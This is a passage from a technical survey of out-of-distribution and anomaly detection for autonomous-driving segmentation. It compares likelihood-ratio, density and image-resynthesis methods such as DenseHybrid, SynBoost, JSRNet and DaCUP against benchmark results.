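What matters for detection is whether an input is better explained as normal or as an unknown object. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) formulates this as a test between two hypotheses. It compares the density of a feature vector among unknown objects with its density in normal scenes:

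$$\text{LR}(z)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

A pixel counts as unknown if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 1 in this example:

| Object | Density, normal model | Density, outlier model | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare truck | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | accept as normal |
| Debris | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | flag as unknown |

The normal model alone would rank the truck as stranger than the debris, so any threshold that caught the debris would also flag the truck. The ratio classifies both correctly because the truck is even less typical of unknown objects than of normal traffic. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if both densities are correct, no other test with the same false positive rate finds more unknown objects. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the features, because rescaling a feature multiplies both densities by the same factor.

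If $p_{\text{out}}$ were constant, the ratio would rank pixels exactly as $-\log p_{\text{in}}$ does. A plain density score is therefore equivalent to a likelihood ratio that assumes unknown objects are spread evenly over the feature space. A better assumption requires some knowledge of what unknown objects look like, which usually comes from proxy outliers.

With proxy outliers, the ratio of the two densities can be estimated without estimating either density. If a yes-or-no classifier trains on equal numbers of normal and outlier features, the odds it gives for "outlier" estimate the ratio. For the debris, an outlier probability of 91% corresponds to a ratio of about 10. The outlier head of Bevandić and colleagues can therefore be read as a likelihood-ratio method, although it contains no density model.

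The ratio can fail too, when an object resembles neither the normal scenes nor the proxies. Suppose a deer of this kind has a density of $10^{-9}$ under the normal model and $10^{-10}$ under the outlier model. The ratio is 0.1, so the detector accepts the deer just as it accepts the truck, although the plain density score would have flagged the deer.

### DenseHybrid, UEM and segment-level ratios

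DenseHybrid, by Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, combines an outlier head with a density estimate. The head trains on outliers from ADE20K and gives the probability $q$ that a pixel is an outlier. The density estimate comes from the segmentation network's own logits, using the same interpretation as the energy score. The anomaly score adds the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$s_{\text{DH}}=\log q-\log\sum_c e^{f_c}=\log q+s_{\text{E}}$$

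The kerb pixel from the earlier examples has an energy of −5.84. If a box on the road has the same energy, the energy score cannot separate them. If the outlier probability is 1% for the kerb and 90% for the box, the combined scores are −10.45 and −5.95, so the box stands out. The density term can in turn help when the head gives a deer a low outlier probability. The formula is not exactly the ratio above, because $q$ is an outlier probability rather than an outlier density, but it also compares evidence for an unknown object with the density of normal scenes.

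The unknown estimation module (UEM) uses the likelihood ratio itself. Shoeb and colleagues describe a generative version, which estimates the normal and outlier densities with a variant of GMMSeg, and another that uses a discriminative model in the ratio. UEM's developers also found that features from a DINOv2 backbone represented unknown objects better than those from CLIP or the supervised transformer Swin.

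A third method computes likelihood ratios for whole segments, using features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of SAM 2, so it can accept or reject an object as a whole. This avoids ragged outlines and scattered specks. The table combines the results that Shoeb and colleagues list for these methods and for the density models that don't use ratios to proxy outliers. Each cell gives AP, FPR95 and component F1, in percent.

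| Method | Outlier data | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | none | 0.8 / 46.4 / 2.3 | 61.7 / 10.4 / 27.6 |
| FlowEneDet | void pixels | 73.7 / 1.0 / 40.0 | 79.8 / 2.9 / 48.1 |
| PixOOD | none | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
| DenseHybrid | proxy objects | 87.1 / 0.2 / 50.7 | 78.7 / 2.1 / 52.3 |
| UEM, generative | proxy objects | 88.3 / 0.4 / 50.9 | – |
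| UEM, discriminative | proxy objects | 94.4 / 0.1 / 43.3 | 81.0 / 1.5 / 46.5 |
| Segment-level ratios | proxy objects | 92.0 / 0.2 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100.0 / 72.6 |

The two versions of UEM are the closest thing to an ablation here, and neither is better on every metric. Replacing the density models with a discriminative one raises AP by six points and cuts FPR95 from 0.4% to 0.1%. At 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, this lower false positive rate raises the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle from about 42% to 74%. But component F1 falls from 50.9% to 43.3%, because the discriminative version flags more false regions, even though it covers the obstacles more completely.

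Missed obstacles could explain why segment-level ratios have an FPR95 of 100%. SAM outlines only what a prompt points to, so an object without a prompt gets no mask. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have no mask, they probably share the lowest possible score with the empty road. The threshold needed to detect 95% of obstacle pixels is then so low that it flags everything. The method outlines the obstacles it finds very well, as its component F1 shows on both datasets, but no threshold separates the ones it misses from the road.

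PixOOD uses no outlier data but performs about as well as DenseHybrid and the generative UEM on RoadObstacle21. Its advantage over DenseHybrid in AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown may come from DINOv2, since DenseHybrid uses an older convolutional network. A strong density-based detector therefore does not need outlier data, but a method that uses it has the best FPR95 on both test sets.

In *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) make outliers from Cityscapes itself to avoid borrowing objects from other datasets. Their method, SLEEG, cuts irregular patches out of street images and pastes them at random positions in others. They had noticed that the same patch gets a different entropy depending on where it is pasted, so an ordinary piece of wall can look anomalous in the middle of a road. The network's weights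 stay fixed, and a small added head learns to recognise the pasted pixels. One of the head's two estimates corrects the energy score, much as in DenseHybrid.

Some pasted patches match their surroundings, such as asphalt on asphalt. SLEEG therefore splits the pasted pixels into two groups by their current anomaly scores and uses only the higher-scoring group as outliers in training. Tu and colleagues report that it performs comparably to methods trained on labelled outliers. But their patches show known classes in the wrong place, so the head may learn to detect misplaced objects more than unknown ones. A tyre on the road is both, but a deer at the edge of a wood is unknown to the network without being out of place.

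## Image resynthesis and reconstruction

Resynthesis methods use a generative network to redraw the street from the predicted labels or from surrounding parts of the image, then compare the result with the original. The redrawn image shows what a normal scene would have in place of an unusual pixel, whereas a density score measures only how unusual the pixel is.

Some early reconstruction methods used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then expand it again. An autoencoder trained on normal streets should reproduce a lost tyre badly, because its training images had none. But Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that autoencoders tend to learn to compress images in general, so they return a slightly worse copy of everything, including the tyre.

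### From the label map back to an image

Lis and colleagues make the copy from the label map instead, which has no way to represent an unknown object. Suppose a cardboard box lies on the road and the segmentation network labels it as road:

1. The segmentation network produces the label map, in which the box has vanished into the road region.
2. A generative network called pix2pixHD turns the label map into a street image and draws asphalt where the box was.
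3. A discrepancy network compares the new image with the original and gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on the box.

The discrepancy network has to learn which differences between the two images come from a wrong label. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because correctly labelled objects also change. The label map records that there is a car but not that it is red, so the generator may draw a grey one, and most other surfaces change in similar ways. The discrepancy network extracts features from both images with VGG, an older pretrained image classifier, and computes how well the features correlate at each position. It processes the label map with a separate small network. A decoder then combines these outputs into a score map.

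The generator works from the labels alone, so the redrawn image contains no information about the scene beyond the label map. It only converts the labels into a form that is easier to compare with a photograph, which may explain why it was useful but not essential. Lis and colleagues tested the discrepancy network without the redrawn image and, separately, without the labels. Both versions were less accurate than the full one but remained competitive.

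### Training with swapped labels

To train the discrepancy network, Lis and colleagues create examples of wrong labels from the hand-made label maps of Cityscapes, without using any unknown objects. They pick objects at random and replace each one's label with another known class, for example relabelling a pedestrian as a car. The generator redraws the scene from the altered map, so the copy has a car-like texture where the photograph shows a pedestrian. The discrepancy network learns to mark the pixels inside the outlines of the altered objects.

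The pedestrian is normal, and only the label is wrong. The network should therefore learn to find mismatches between a photograph and its labels, whatever the object is. But because the training relabels only foreground objects, the network could learn to flag every person and car. Lis and colleagues show a scene in which one segmentation network mislabelled some of the people and another labelled them correctly. The discrepancy network flagged people only in the first case, though a single scene is weak evidence.

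### Results on Lost and Found and Road Anomaly

Lis and colleagues tested the method with two segmentation networks trained on BDD100K. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of four networks, and an autoencoder for small patches of road. Their method had the largest area under the ROC curve on LostAndFound and on RoadAnomaly, which they collected for the purpose. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) cites areas of 0.82 on whole LostAndFound images, 0.93 on the road alone and 0.83 on RoadAnomaly.

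These numbers overstate the method's performance, because the false alarms that matter when obstacles are rare barely affect the ROC area. Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the method with a stronger segmentation network and generator, which raised the three values to 0.93, 0.99 and 0.86. On the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which come from the same recordings, the rebuilt version had an AP of only 5.7% and an FPR95 of 48.1%, hardly better than the 2.9% and 44.8% of softmax entropy.

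Many of the false alarms lie beside the road. The original method had an AP of 67.0% and an FPR95 of 6.0% when *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* evaluated it on only the road area of the same hidden images. The two implementations differ, but that probably does not explain such a large gap. Some of the alarms beside the road are correct. In one LostAndFound image, the discrepancy network marked a rubbish bin, which has no Cityscapes class, but the annotators had not labelled it as an obstacle.

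RoadAnomaly has labelling problems too. Di Biase and colleagues point out that it labels a rock in the middle of the road as an anomaly but the same kind of rock next to the road as normal. They left the dataset out of their main experiments for this reason and because 60 images are too few.

### Detecting adversarial attacks

Because an adversarial attack changes the label map but hardly changes the photograph, redrawing the scene from the labels should reveal it. Lis and colleagues tested this with two attack methods, DAG and Houdini, which they used either to shift every pixel's label by a constant offset or to give the whole image a single label. A scene redrawn from such a map looks nothing like the photograph, so the detector doesn't need a discrepancy network. It measures the distance between the two images' edge directions and uses logistic regression on that distance to decide whether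 the photograph was attacked.

Lis and colleagues compared resynthesis with an earlier detector of adversarial attacks, which checks whether overlapping crops of an image get consistent labels. Averaged over the eight combinations of attack, goal and segmentation network, the area under the ROC curve on Cityscapes was 99.5% for resynthesis and 97.6% for the earlier detector. On BDD100K, it was 96.9% for resynthesis and 98.3% for the earlier detector. The generator had trained only on Cityscapes, which may explain the slightly lower result on BDD100K's American streets. Resynthesis needs one pass through the segmentation network and the generator, while the earlier detector compares 50 pairs of crops.

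Both attacks rewrite the entire label map, which makes them easy to notice. An attack that erased a single pedestrian would change the edges in only a small part of the redrawn image, and a distance computed over the whole image might miss it. Lis and colleagues argue that their comparison is hard to fool because an attacker can't compute gradients through it. They did not test an attack designed to fool both the segmentation network and the detector at once.

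### SynBoost: adding uncertainty and void objects

Resynthesis works best when the segmentation network gives the whole unknown object one wrong label. Di Biase and colleagues describe two other outcomes. The network may merge the object with the background, as when it labels a box as road, or split it into fragments, as when it labels a dog partly as person, partly as vegetation and partly as terrain. The generator cannot produce a sensible image from such fragments, so comparison with the original becomes unreliable. Softmax entropy is often high for fragmented objects but low when the network is confident in a single wrong label. Their method, SynBoost, therefore combines resynthesis with softmax entropy.

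Its comparison network receives the original image, the redrawn image, the label map and three uncertainty maps. Two of the maps come from the softmax output. The third, the perceptual difference, compares VGG features of the original image $x$ and the redrawn image $r$ at each pixel:

$$V(x,r)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{M_i}\,\lVert F_i(x)-F_i(r)\rVert_1$$

Here $F_i$ gives the features from layer $i$, and $M_i$ is the number of values in that layer. These features depend less on colour than raw pixels do, so a red car and a grey car should be closer to each other than either is to asphalt. SynBoost uses the three maps to guide the comparison network, then combines them with the network's output in a weighted average.

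Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training data. Swapping labels in hand-made maps produces anomalies with clean outlines, whereas the predicted map of an unknown object is often ragged. They therefore added void objects from Cityscapes and labelled them as anomalies. They acknowledge that SynBoost thus loses the advantage of needing no outlier data, and Chan and colleagues rightly list it as a method that uses such data. The segmentation network and the generator still train only on known classes.

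The table shows what each addition contributes on the public Fishyscapes images. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent, averaged over five training runs. The versions without uncertainty maps probably also leave out the final averaging.

| Version | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55 / 40 | 62 / 26 |
| Without final averaging | 58 / 66 | 57 / 41 |
| Without uncertainty maps | 39 / 64 | 38 / 51 |
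| Without uncertainty maps and void objects | 15 / 63 | 14 / 57 |
| Rebuilt method of Lis and colleagues | 6 / 48 | 8 / 63 |

The void objects add 24 points of AP on both datasets, slightly more than the 19 from the uncertainty maps. Much of SynBoost's improvement over the older method therefore comes from a form of outlier exposure. Averaging the uncertainty maps into the final score mainly reduces false alarms, which Di Biase and colleagues attribute to the comparison network's overconfidence. AP varied by five to nine points between runs for most versions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

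On the hidden test images, SynBoost had an AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and 72.6% and 18.8% on Static. Its results depend on the quality of the networks it uses. With a faster but weaker segmentation network and generator, AP on the public Lost and Found images fell from 55.1% to 36.0%.

### Erasing patches of road

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* describes a method that reconstructs patches of road from the surrounding image, whereas a generator that works from labels produces the road without information about its appearance. The method needs the image and a mask of the road area, which can come from a segmentation network. An inpainting network, trained on general photographs of places, replaces a square of 200 by 200 pixels based on the surrounding 400 by 400 pixels. If an obstacle such as a box lies inside the square, the network is likely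 to replace it with plain road.

If the box lies only partly inside, the inpainting network may use the visible part to draw the rest of it. The squares therefore overlap by 70%, which means a new one starts every 60 pixels. An object up to 140 pixels wide and high always fits completely into at least one square. The method averages the overlapping fills and gives more weight to those whose centre is close. For a pixel at $(u,v)$ and a square of side $s$ centred at $(u_j,v_j)$, the weight before normalisation is

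$$w_j=1-\frac{2}{s}\max\big(|u-u_j|,\,|v-v_j|\big)$$

A square centred on the pixel has a weight of 1, and one centred 60 pixels to the side has a weight of 0.4. Averaging softens the fill, but squares that contain only part of an obstacle leave traces of it.

A discrepancy network then compares the original image with the inpainted road. It is trained on people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs cut out of Cityscapes and pasted onto the road at small sizes. These are all known classes, but the network learns to treat them as obstacles when they appear on the road surface.

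In the ablation below, every version that uses a discrepancy network has its own retrained one. Road Obstacles is the daylight part of a dataset recorded for the same work, and its road surfaces often differ from those in Cityscapes. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in percent and measured only on the road.

| Version | Road Obstacles | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 / 2.3 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
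| Image redrawn from labels | 69.9 / 8.4 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
| Two copies of the original image | 81.9 / 2.8 | 84.8 / 2.9 |
| Plain colour difference, no discrepancy network | 15.3 / 40.2 | 21.1 / 48.4 |

When the discrepancy network gets a second copy of the original image instead of an inpainted one, AP falls by less than three points. Nearly all the performance therefore comes from training the network to find pasted objects on roads, much as in outlier exposure. The inpainted image probably helps a little, because the hidden Fishyscapes images show a similar gain of 2.2 points. An image redrawn from labels makes detection worse than having no second image. The discrepancy network may rely on the redrawn image during training even though its artefacts are a poor guide on new roads.

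### JSRNet: reconstructing only the road

Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021), in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, also concentrate on the road but avoid a general-purpose generator. Their method, JSRNet, adds a small decoder to a frozen segmentation network. The decoder reconstructs the image from a coarse feature map that has only four numbers for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Each block contains 768 colour values, so the decoder can reproduce little more than the general appearance of a road.

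JSRNet compares the reconstruction with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two windows of 11 by 11 pixels with means $\mu_u,\mu_v$, variances $\sigma_u^2,\sigma_v^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}$$

with $c_1=0.0001$ and $c_2=0.0009$ for brightness values between 0 and 1. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1.

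Training pushes SSIM towards 1 on the road and towards 0 everywhere else. If $R$ is the set of road pixels and $A$ the set of all others, the loss is, apart from a tiny margin,

$$L_R=\frac{1}{2|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(1-\text{SSIM}_i)+\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\max(0,\text{SSIM}_i)$$

(Vojir and colleagues' paper swaps the two terms by mistake, and a later paper on the successor method corrects the error.) Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, JSRNet is explicitly trained to produce poor reconstructions of everything except road.

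A final module combines the SSIM error with the segmentation network's logits and classifies each pixel as road or anomaly. All training images come from Cityscapes. Ordinary street images rarely have foreign objects in the middle of the road, so Vojir and colleagues paste up to ten random polygons onto the road. Each polygon contains either a piece of the image from outside the road or a random colour with noise.

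The ablation averages results over the road areas of LostAndFound, RoadAnomaly, Road Obstacles and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Fishyscapes Lost and Found is a subset of LostAndFound, so similar images count twice.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network only | 31.9% | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction error only | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| Both, multiplied | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Both, with trained combination but no reconstruction loss | 79.1% | 4.9% |
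| Full JSRNet | 82.9% | 5.1% |
| JSRNet without random polygons | 60.9% | 11.5% |

The fourth version trains only on the final road-or-anomaly decision, so it never has to reconstruct a road. It still comes within four points of the full method in AP and has a slightly lower FPR95. The random polygons add 22 points of AP, so, as with road erasing, the detector benefits more from artificial obstacles than from an accurate copy of the road.

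JSRNet's remaining false alarms often lie on lane markings and long cracks. This may be because SSIM is low where the decoder fails to reproduce high-contrast detail. If the decoder returns a flat grey surface with the right average brightness, the covariance is zero and SSIM reduces to $c_2/(\sigma^2+c_2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the original window. SSIM is then 0.69 on smooth asphalt with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.08 on a crack with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.01 on the edge of a white line with a standard deviation of 0.3. The line therefore looks like an obstacle unless the decoder reproduces it or the final module learns to ignore it.

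### DaCUP: several kinds of road

Four numbers per position may be enough to represent Cityscapes asphalt, but not asphalt, gravel and cobblestones together. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) introduces DaCUP, which extends JSRNet with three additions to handle this variety of road surfaces.

The bottleneck now produces embeddings, which training arranges so that road lies far from everything else. For a road sample $e_a$, another road sample $e_p$ and a sample $e_n$ from something else, the main part of the loss is

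$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert e_a-e_p\rVert-\lVert e_a-e_n\rVert+m\big)$$

The loss is zero once the other object is at least the margin $m$ farther from the first road sample than the second road sample is. Vojíř and Matas choose road samples that are already similar to each other, so gravel samples only have to be close to other gravel samples and can form a cluster away from asphalt.

DaCUP also compares each pixel with the rest of the road in the same image. It averages the embeddings of all positions that seem to be road and measures each position's distance from this average. On a gravel road, most of the gravel is close to the average even if the training images had no gravel, while a box should be farther away. But DaCUP computes only one average for each estimate of the road area, so if a street changes from asphalt to cobblestones, both surfaces may be farther from the average.

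DaCUP's last addition is an inpainting filter, which removes poorly reconstructed regions and fills them in from their surroundings. A broken lane marking usually continues outside the removed region, so the inpainting network can redraw it and the result differs little from the original image. The difference is larger for a box because the surroundings give the network no basis for redrawing it. DaCUP measures this difference with fixed VGG features, as in SynBoost's perceptual difference, to avoid training another comparison network on artificial obstacles.

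Vojíř and Matas trained on a mixture of Cityscapes and BDD100K and tested mainly on RoadObstacle21 and its validation images. Adding the embedding to JSRNet raised AP only from 61.3% to 63.0% but cut FPR95 from 10.0% to 3.9%. Adding the distances brought AP to 80.5% and FPR95 to 2.7%, and adding inpainting brought them to 86.1% and 1.5%. They labelled the test images themselves for this comparison, so DaCUP's official result on the same images may be a little optimistic, since its developers could see which design worked best there.

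Vojíř and Matas also applied a simpler version of the inpainting filter to other detectors. It raised the AP of maximum softmax from 11.8% to 41.3% but barely changed its FPR95. SynBoost gained seven points of AP. For entropy maximization, AP stayed at about 86%, while FPR95 fell from 1.9% to 1.0%. The threshold was tuned separately for each detector, so the gains could be smaller on new images. The filter is still a useful addition, because it roughly halved the false alarms of entropy maximization, which was already a strong detector.

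### DOoD: reconstructing features by removing noise

Newer generators can reconstruct features instead of images. DOoD uses a diffusion model, which other methods use to generate artificial outliers. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to normal examples. To detect anomalies, it can add noise to a pixel's features, reconstruct the originals and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

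A one-dimensional example shows why the error is larger for unfamiliar features. Suppose normal features and the added noise each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best possible denoiser then halves the noisy value. For a normal feature of 0.5, the mean squared error is $0.25^2+0.25\approx0.31$. For an unfamiliar feature of 6, it is $3^2+0.25=9.25$, because the denoiser pulls the value towards the normal range.

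This approach is closely related to the density models. If $\tilde z$ is the noisy feature, $\hat z$ the best estimate of the original, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $p_\sigma$ the density of noisy normal features, then

$$\hat z-\tilde z=\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde z)$$

The correction points towards values more probable under the normal data, so Yan and Elger group DOoD with DenseHybrid instead of SynBoost. They also credit it with generalising well across datasets. DOoD avoids visible flaws in a redrawn street, but a rare truck may still have a high denoising error, just as it may have a low density under a density model.

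### Results of the image-based methods

The table compares the methods that redraw or reconstruct images, using the benchmark results that Vojíř and Matas list. Each cell gives AP, FPR95 and component F1, in percent.

| Method | Artificial training anomalies | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues | swapped labels | 37.7 / 4.7 / 8.4 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 19.2 |
| SynBoost | swapped labels, void objects | 71.3 / 3.2 / 37.6 | 81.7 / 4.6 / 48.7 |
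| Road erasing | pasted Cityscapes objects | 54.1 / 47.1 / 36.0 | 82.9 / 35.8 / 52.3 |
| JSRNet | random polygons | 28.1 / 28.9 / 11.0 | 74.2 / 6.6 / 36.0 |
| DaCUP | random polygons | 81.5 / 1.1 / 46.0 | 81.4 / 7.4 / 51.1 |

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the roads resemble those in Cityscapes, SynBoost, road erasing and DaCUP have almost the same AP. They differ much more on RoadObstacle21. DaCUP does best there, but its FPR95 of 1.1% means that only about a fifth of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle. Entropy maximization with a meta classifier achieves similar results without an image generator or reconstruction module. Vojíř and Matas report that DaCUP often misses small, distant objects, probably because it works with coarse features.

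### Plausible mistakes and poor copies

Resynthesis can miss an unknown object when the wrong label still produces a convincing copy. Lis and colleagues show examples in which the segmentation network labelled animals as people and hay on a vehicle as vegetation, and the redrawn shapes resembled the originals closely enough that the discrepancy network missed them. They argue that the car still detects an obstacle, because the label map shows a person. This is a fair defence for collision avoidance, and the more dangerous error of labelling a box as road is easier to detect by redrawing. But the planning software may predict a deer's movements as if it were a pedestrian.

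Known objects can also be wrongly flagged as unknown when the generator draws them badly or when they look unusual. Lis and colleagues found high scores on an unfamiliar type of fence and on a dark sky, although both were correctly labelled. The generator drew a typical fence and a bright sky, and the discrepancy network responded to the difference.

An inpainting network can worsen detection in scenes unlike its training images. Inpainting reduced DaCUP's false alarms on roads but increased them at sea. Vojíř and Matas retrained DaCUP to treat water and sky as normal and everything else as an obstacle, but kept an inpainting network that had never been trained on marine images. Within 15 metres of the boat, the F1 score for obstacles was 86.0% without inpainting and 73.6% with it, because the network added details that weren't in the scene, which led to false alarms.

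### Unfamiliar road surfaces

Road texture is a particular problem for methods that compare surfaces. The patch autoencoder that Lis and colleagues tested did much better on LostAndFound when they scored only the road, but it did poorly on RoadAnomaly, where many road textures differ from those in Cityscapes.

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* tests the effect of texture more directly. The full method adds noise to the training images to imitate rough surfaces. Without this noise, AP on Road Obstacles fell from 84.7% to 77.7% and FPR95 rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. On the smoother roads of the Fishyscapes validation images, AP changed by 0.2 points and FPR95 did not change. Tests on asphalt like that in Cityscapes can therefore fail to show whether a detector handles rough roads.

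JSRNet shows a similar weakness. On the 105 daylight images of Road Obstacles, Vojir and colleagues measured an AP of 73.9% with one version of the segmentation network and 84.0% with another. On RoadObstacle21, which adds images with more varied surfaces and lighting, JSRNet's AP is 28.1%. Surfaces are a likely cause of the drop, because DaCUP improves most on this test set, but differences in obstacle size may also contribute.

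More varied training images help only if the model can represent them. The table shows how JSRNet performed on RoadObstacle21 and its validation images with and without DaCUP's embedding, using the labels that Vojíř and Matas drew. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. BDD100K has about four times as many images as Cityscapes.

| Training images | JSRNet | JSRNet with embedding |
|---|---|---|
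| Cityscapes | 56.2 / 26.3 | 48.4 / 5.9 |
| Mixture of both, same number as Cityscapes | 61.3 / 10.0 | 63.0 / 3.9 |
| All of Cityscapes and BDD100K | 52.2 / 22.9 | 78.5 / 2.7 |

JSRNet with its original bottleneck got worse when the full BDD100K data replaced the small mixture, but with the embedding, the same data raised AP by more than 15 points. On Cityscapes alone, the embedding lowered AP but greatly reduced FPR95. The extra images contain ordinary labelled roads and no unknown objects, so they would probably be easier for a carmaker to collect than images of realistic obstacles.

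### Obstacles outside the predicted road

Methods that examine only the road depend on how accurately it is located. On the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, road erasing had an AP of 91.3% and an FPR95 of 1.0% when given the true road area. With a road area predicted by a segmentation network, AP was still 84.8%, but FPR95 rose to 99.1%. The prediction left out parts of the road, so the method never examined the obstacles there. In one image, the segmentation network assigned both an obstacle and a vehicle's nearby shadow to the background.

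*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* defends searching only the predicted road by arguing that a car plans its path only through that area, so it would not drive into the excluded area. This holds while the prediction stays the same. If the prediction for the next frame adds the missing area to the road, an obstacle there may appear in the car's path with less distance left to brake. The search also misses a deer standing beside the road until it steps onto the asphalt.

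## Gains over post-hoc scores in matched comparisons

Every family includes methods that far outperform maximum softmax on at least one benchmark. Most of these methods also use a better segmentation network than the maximum softmax entry, so the benchmark results don't show how much the method itself adds. Measuring that requires a matched comparison, in which both scores come from the same network and test images.

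### What differs between two benchmark entries

Entrants in SegmentMeIfYouCan choose their own network, pretraining, street images and post-processing, so each result reflects the whole system. For example, the entropy maximization entry includes the meta classifier, UEM uses DINOv2 features, and NFlowJS was trained on three street datasets instead of one.

Post-processing can improve a detector as much as outlier data does. In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) added SAM to existing detectors and trained the combination on pasted COCO objects. On RoadAnomaly, this raised the AP of RbA, which had already trained on outliers, from 85.4% to 92.5%. The original outlier training had also added seven points.

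Papers sometimes report different results for the same method on what seems to be the same test. For RbA with outliers on RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 0.08%. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) list 91.8% and 0.50% in *LARAD*, and Zheng and colleagues list 98.2% and 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues' figures probably come from the 30 public validation images, because Yan and Elger list many of the same numbers for other methods and label them as validation results. Maximum softmax has an AP of 43.4% on those images and 15.7% on the hidden ones. The other two RbA results may differ because of the backbone, since Shoeb and colleagues write that RbA used Swin-L, while Zheng and colleagues describe it with the smaller Swin-B.

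The table compares the families, with each cell giving AP, then FPR95, in percent. Most of the results for RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown come from Shoeb and colleagues, and most of those for RoadAnomaly21 come from Mu and colleagues. The NFlowJS row and the RoadAnomaly21 results for the two post-hoc scores come from the papers discussed earlier.

| Family | Method | Outlier data | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown | RoadAnomaly21 |
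|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Maximum softmax | none | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 | 28.0 / 72.1 |
| Post-hoc | RbA | none | 87.9 / 3.3 | – | 86.1 / 15.9 |
| Outlier exposure | RbA | proxy objects | 95.1 / 0.1 | 79.3 / 22.6 | 90.9 / 11.6 |
| Outlier exposure | UNO | proxy objects | 93.2 / 0.2 | – | 96.3 / 2.0 |
| Outlier exposure | PEBAL | proxy objects | 5.0 / 12.7 | – | 49.1 / 40.8 |
| Outlier exposure | LARAD | misplaced street objects and others | 90.6 / 0.1 | – | 96.6 / 2.5 |
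| Generated samples | NFlowJS | generated patches | 85.5 / 0.4 | 89.3 / 0.7 | 56.9 / 34.7 |
| Density | PixOOD | none | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 | 68.9 / 54.3 |
| Density | UEM | proxy objects | 94.4 / 0.1 | 81.0 / 1.5 | 95.6 / 4.7 |
| Reconstruction | DaCUP | random polygons | 81.5 / 1.1 | 81.4 / 7.4 | – |
| Reconstruction | DOoD | none | 64.3 / 2.6 | 79.5 / 3.7 | – |

LARAD, the newest method here, adds a trained branch to a frozen network with a DINOv2 backbone. Its training data include over 6,000 images in which ordinary background objects from Cityscapes lie on the road.

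No method leads on every measure. In Mu and colleagues' list, LARAD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly21 and UNO has the best FPR95. On RoadObstacle21, MultiShiftSeg, which scores individual pixels, has the best AP (95.3%), and OoDDINO, which refines its detections with large foundation models, has the best FPR95 (0.05%).

The Fishyscapes results are harder to rank. For Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.6% for PixOOD, 77.8% for LARAD, 74.8% for UNO and 70.8% for RbA. Yan and Elger label the same RbA value as a validation result. Mu and colleagues list 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, while Yan and Elger list 69.4%, so the first list probably mixes results from validation and hidden test images. On Fishyscapes Static, LARAD reaches 98.0%, UNO 95.8% and Mask2Anomaly 95.2%, but detectors trained on pasted objects have an advantage there because the test objects are also pasted.

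### Outlier exposure on a single network

Shoeb and colleagues ran a matched experiment using a DINOv2 encoder with a feature pyramid decoder, which combines features at several resolutions. The network had an mIoU of 83% on Cityscapes. They computed the maximum logit and entropy from it, then applied entropy maximization with COCO outliers but no meta classifier. Each cell gives AP, FPR95 and component F1, in percent.

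| Score | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.73 / 4.26 / 21.89 | 60.19 / 12.88 / 41.32 |
| Entropy | 42.73 / 4.27 / 15.04 | 36.87 / 14.86 / 30.37 |
| Entropy maximization | 81.51 / 0.99 / 38.92 | 85.42 / 1.15 / 58.80 |

The gap of nearly seven points in component F1 on RoadObstacle21 supports the suspicion that the repeated AP of 42.73% is a copying error, because two scores that rank pixels almost identically should find almost the same objects. If the maximum logit's true AP is higher, outlier training adds less than the apparent 39 points over the better post-hoc score.

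The results on LostAndFound-NoKnown don't have this problem. Outlier training adds 49 points of AP over entropy but only 25 over the maximum logit. The 25-point gain is the better measure of what outlier training contributes, because anyone with the trained network could use the maximum logit instead of entropy without extra computation.
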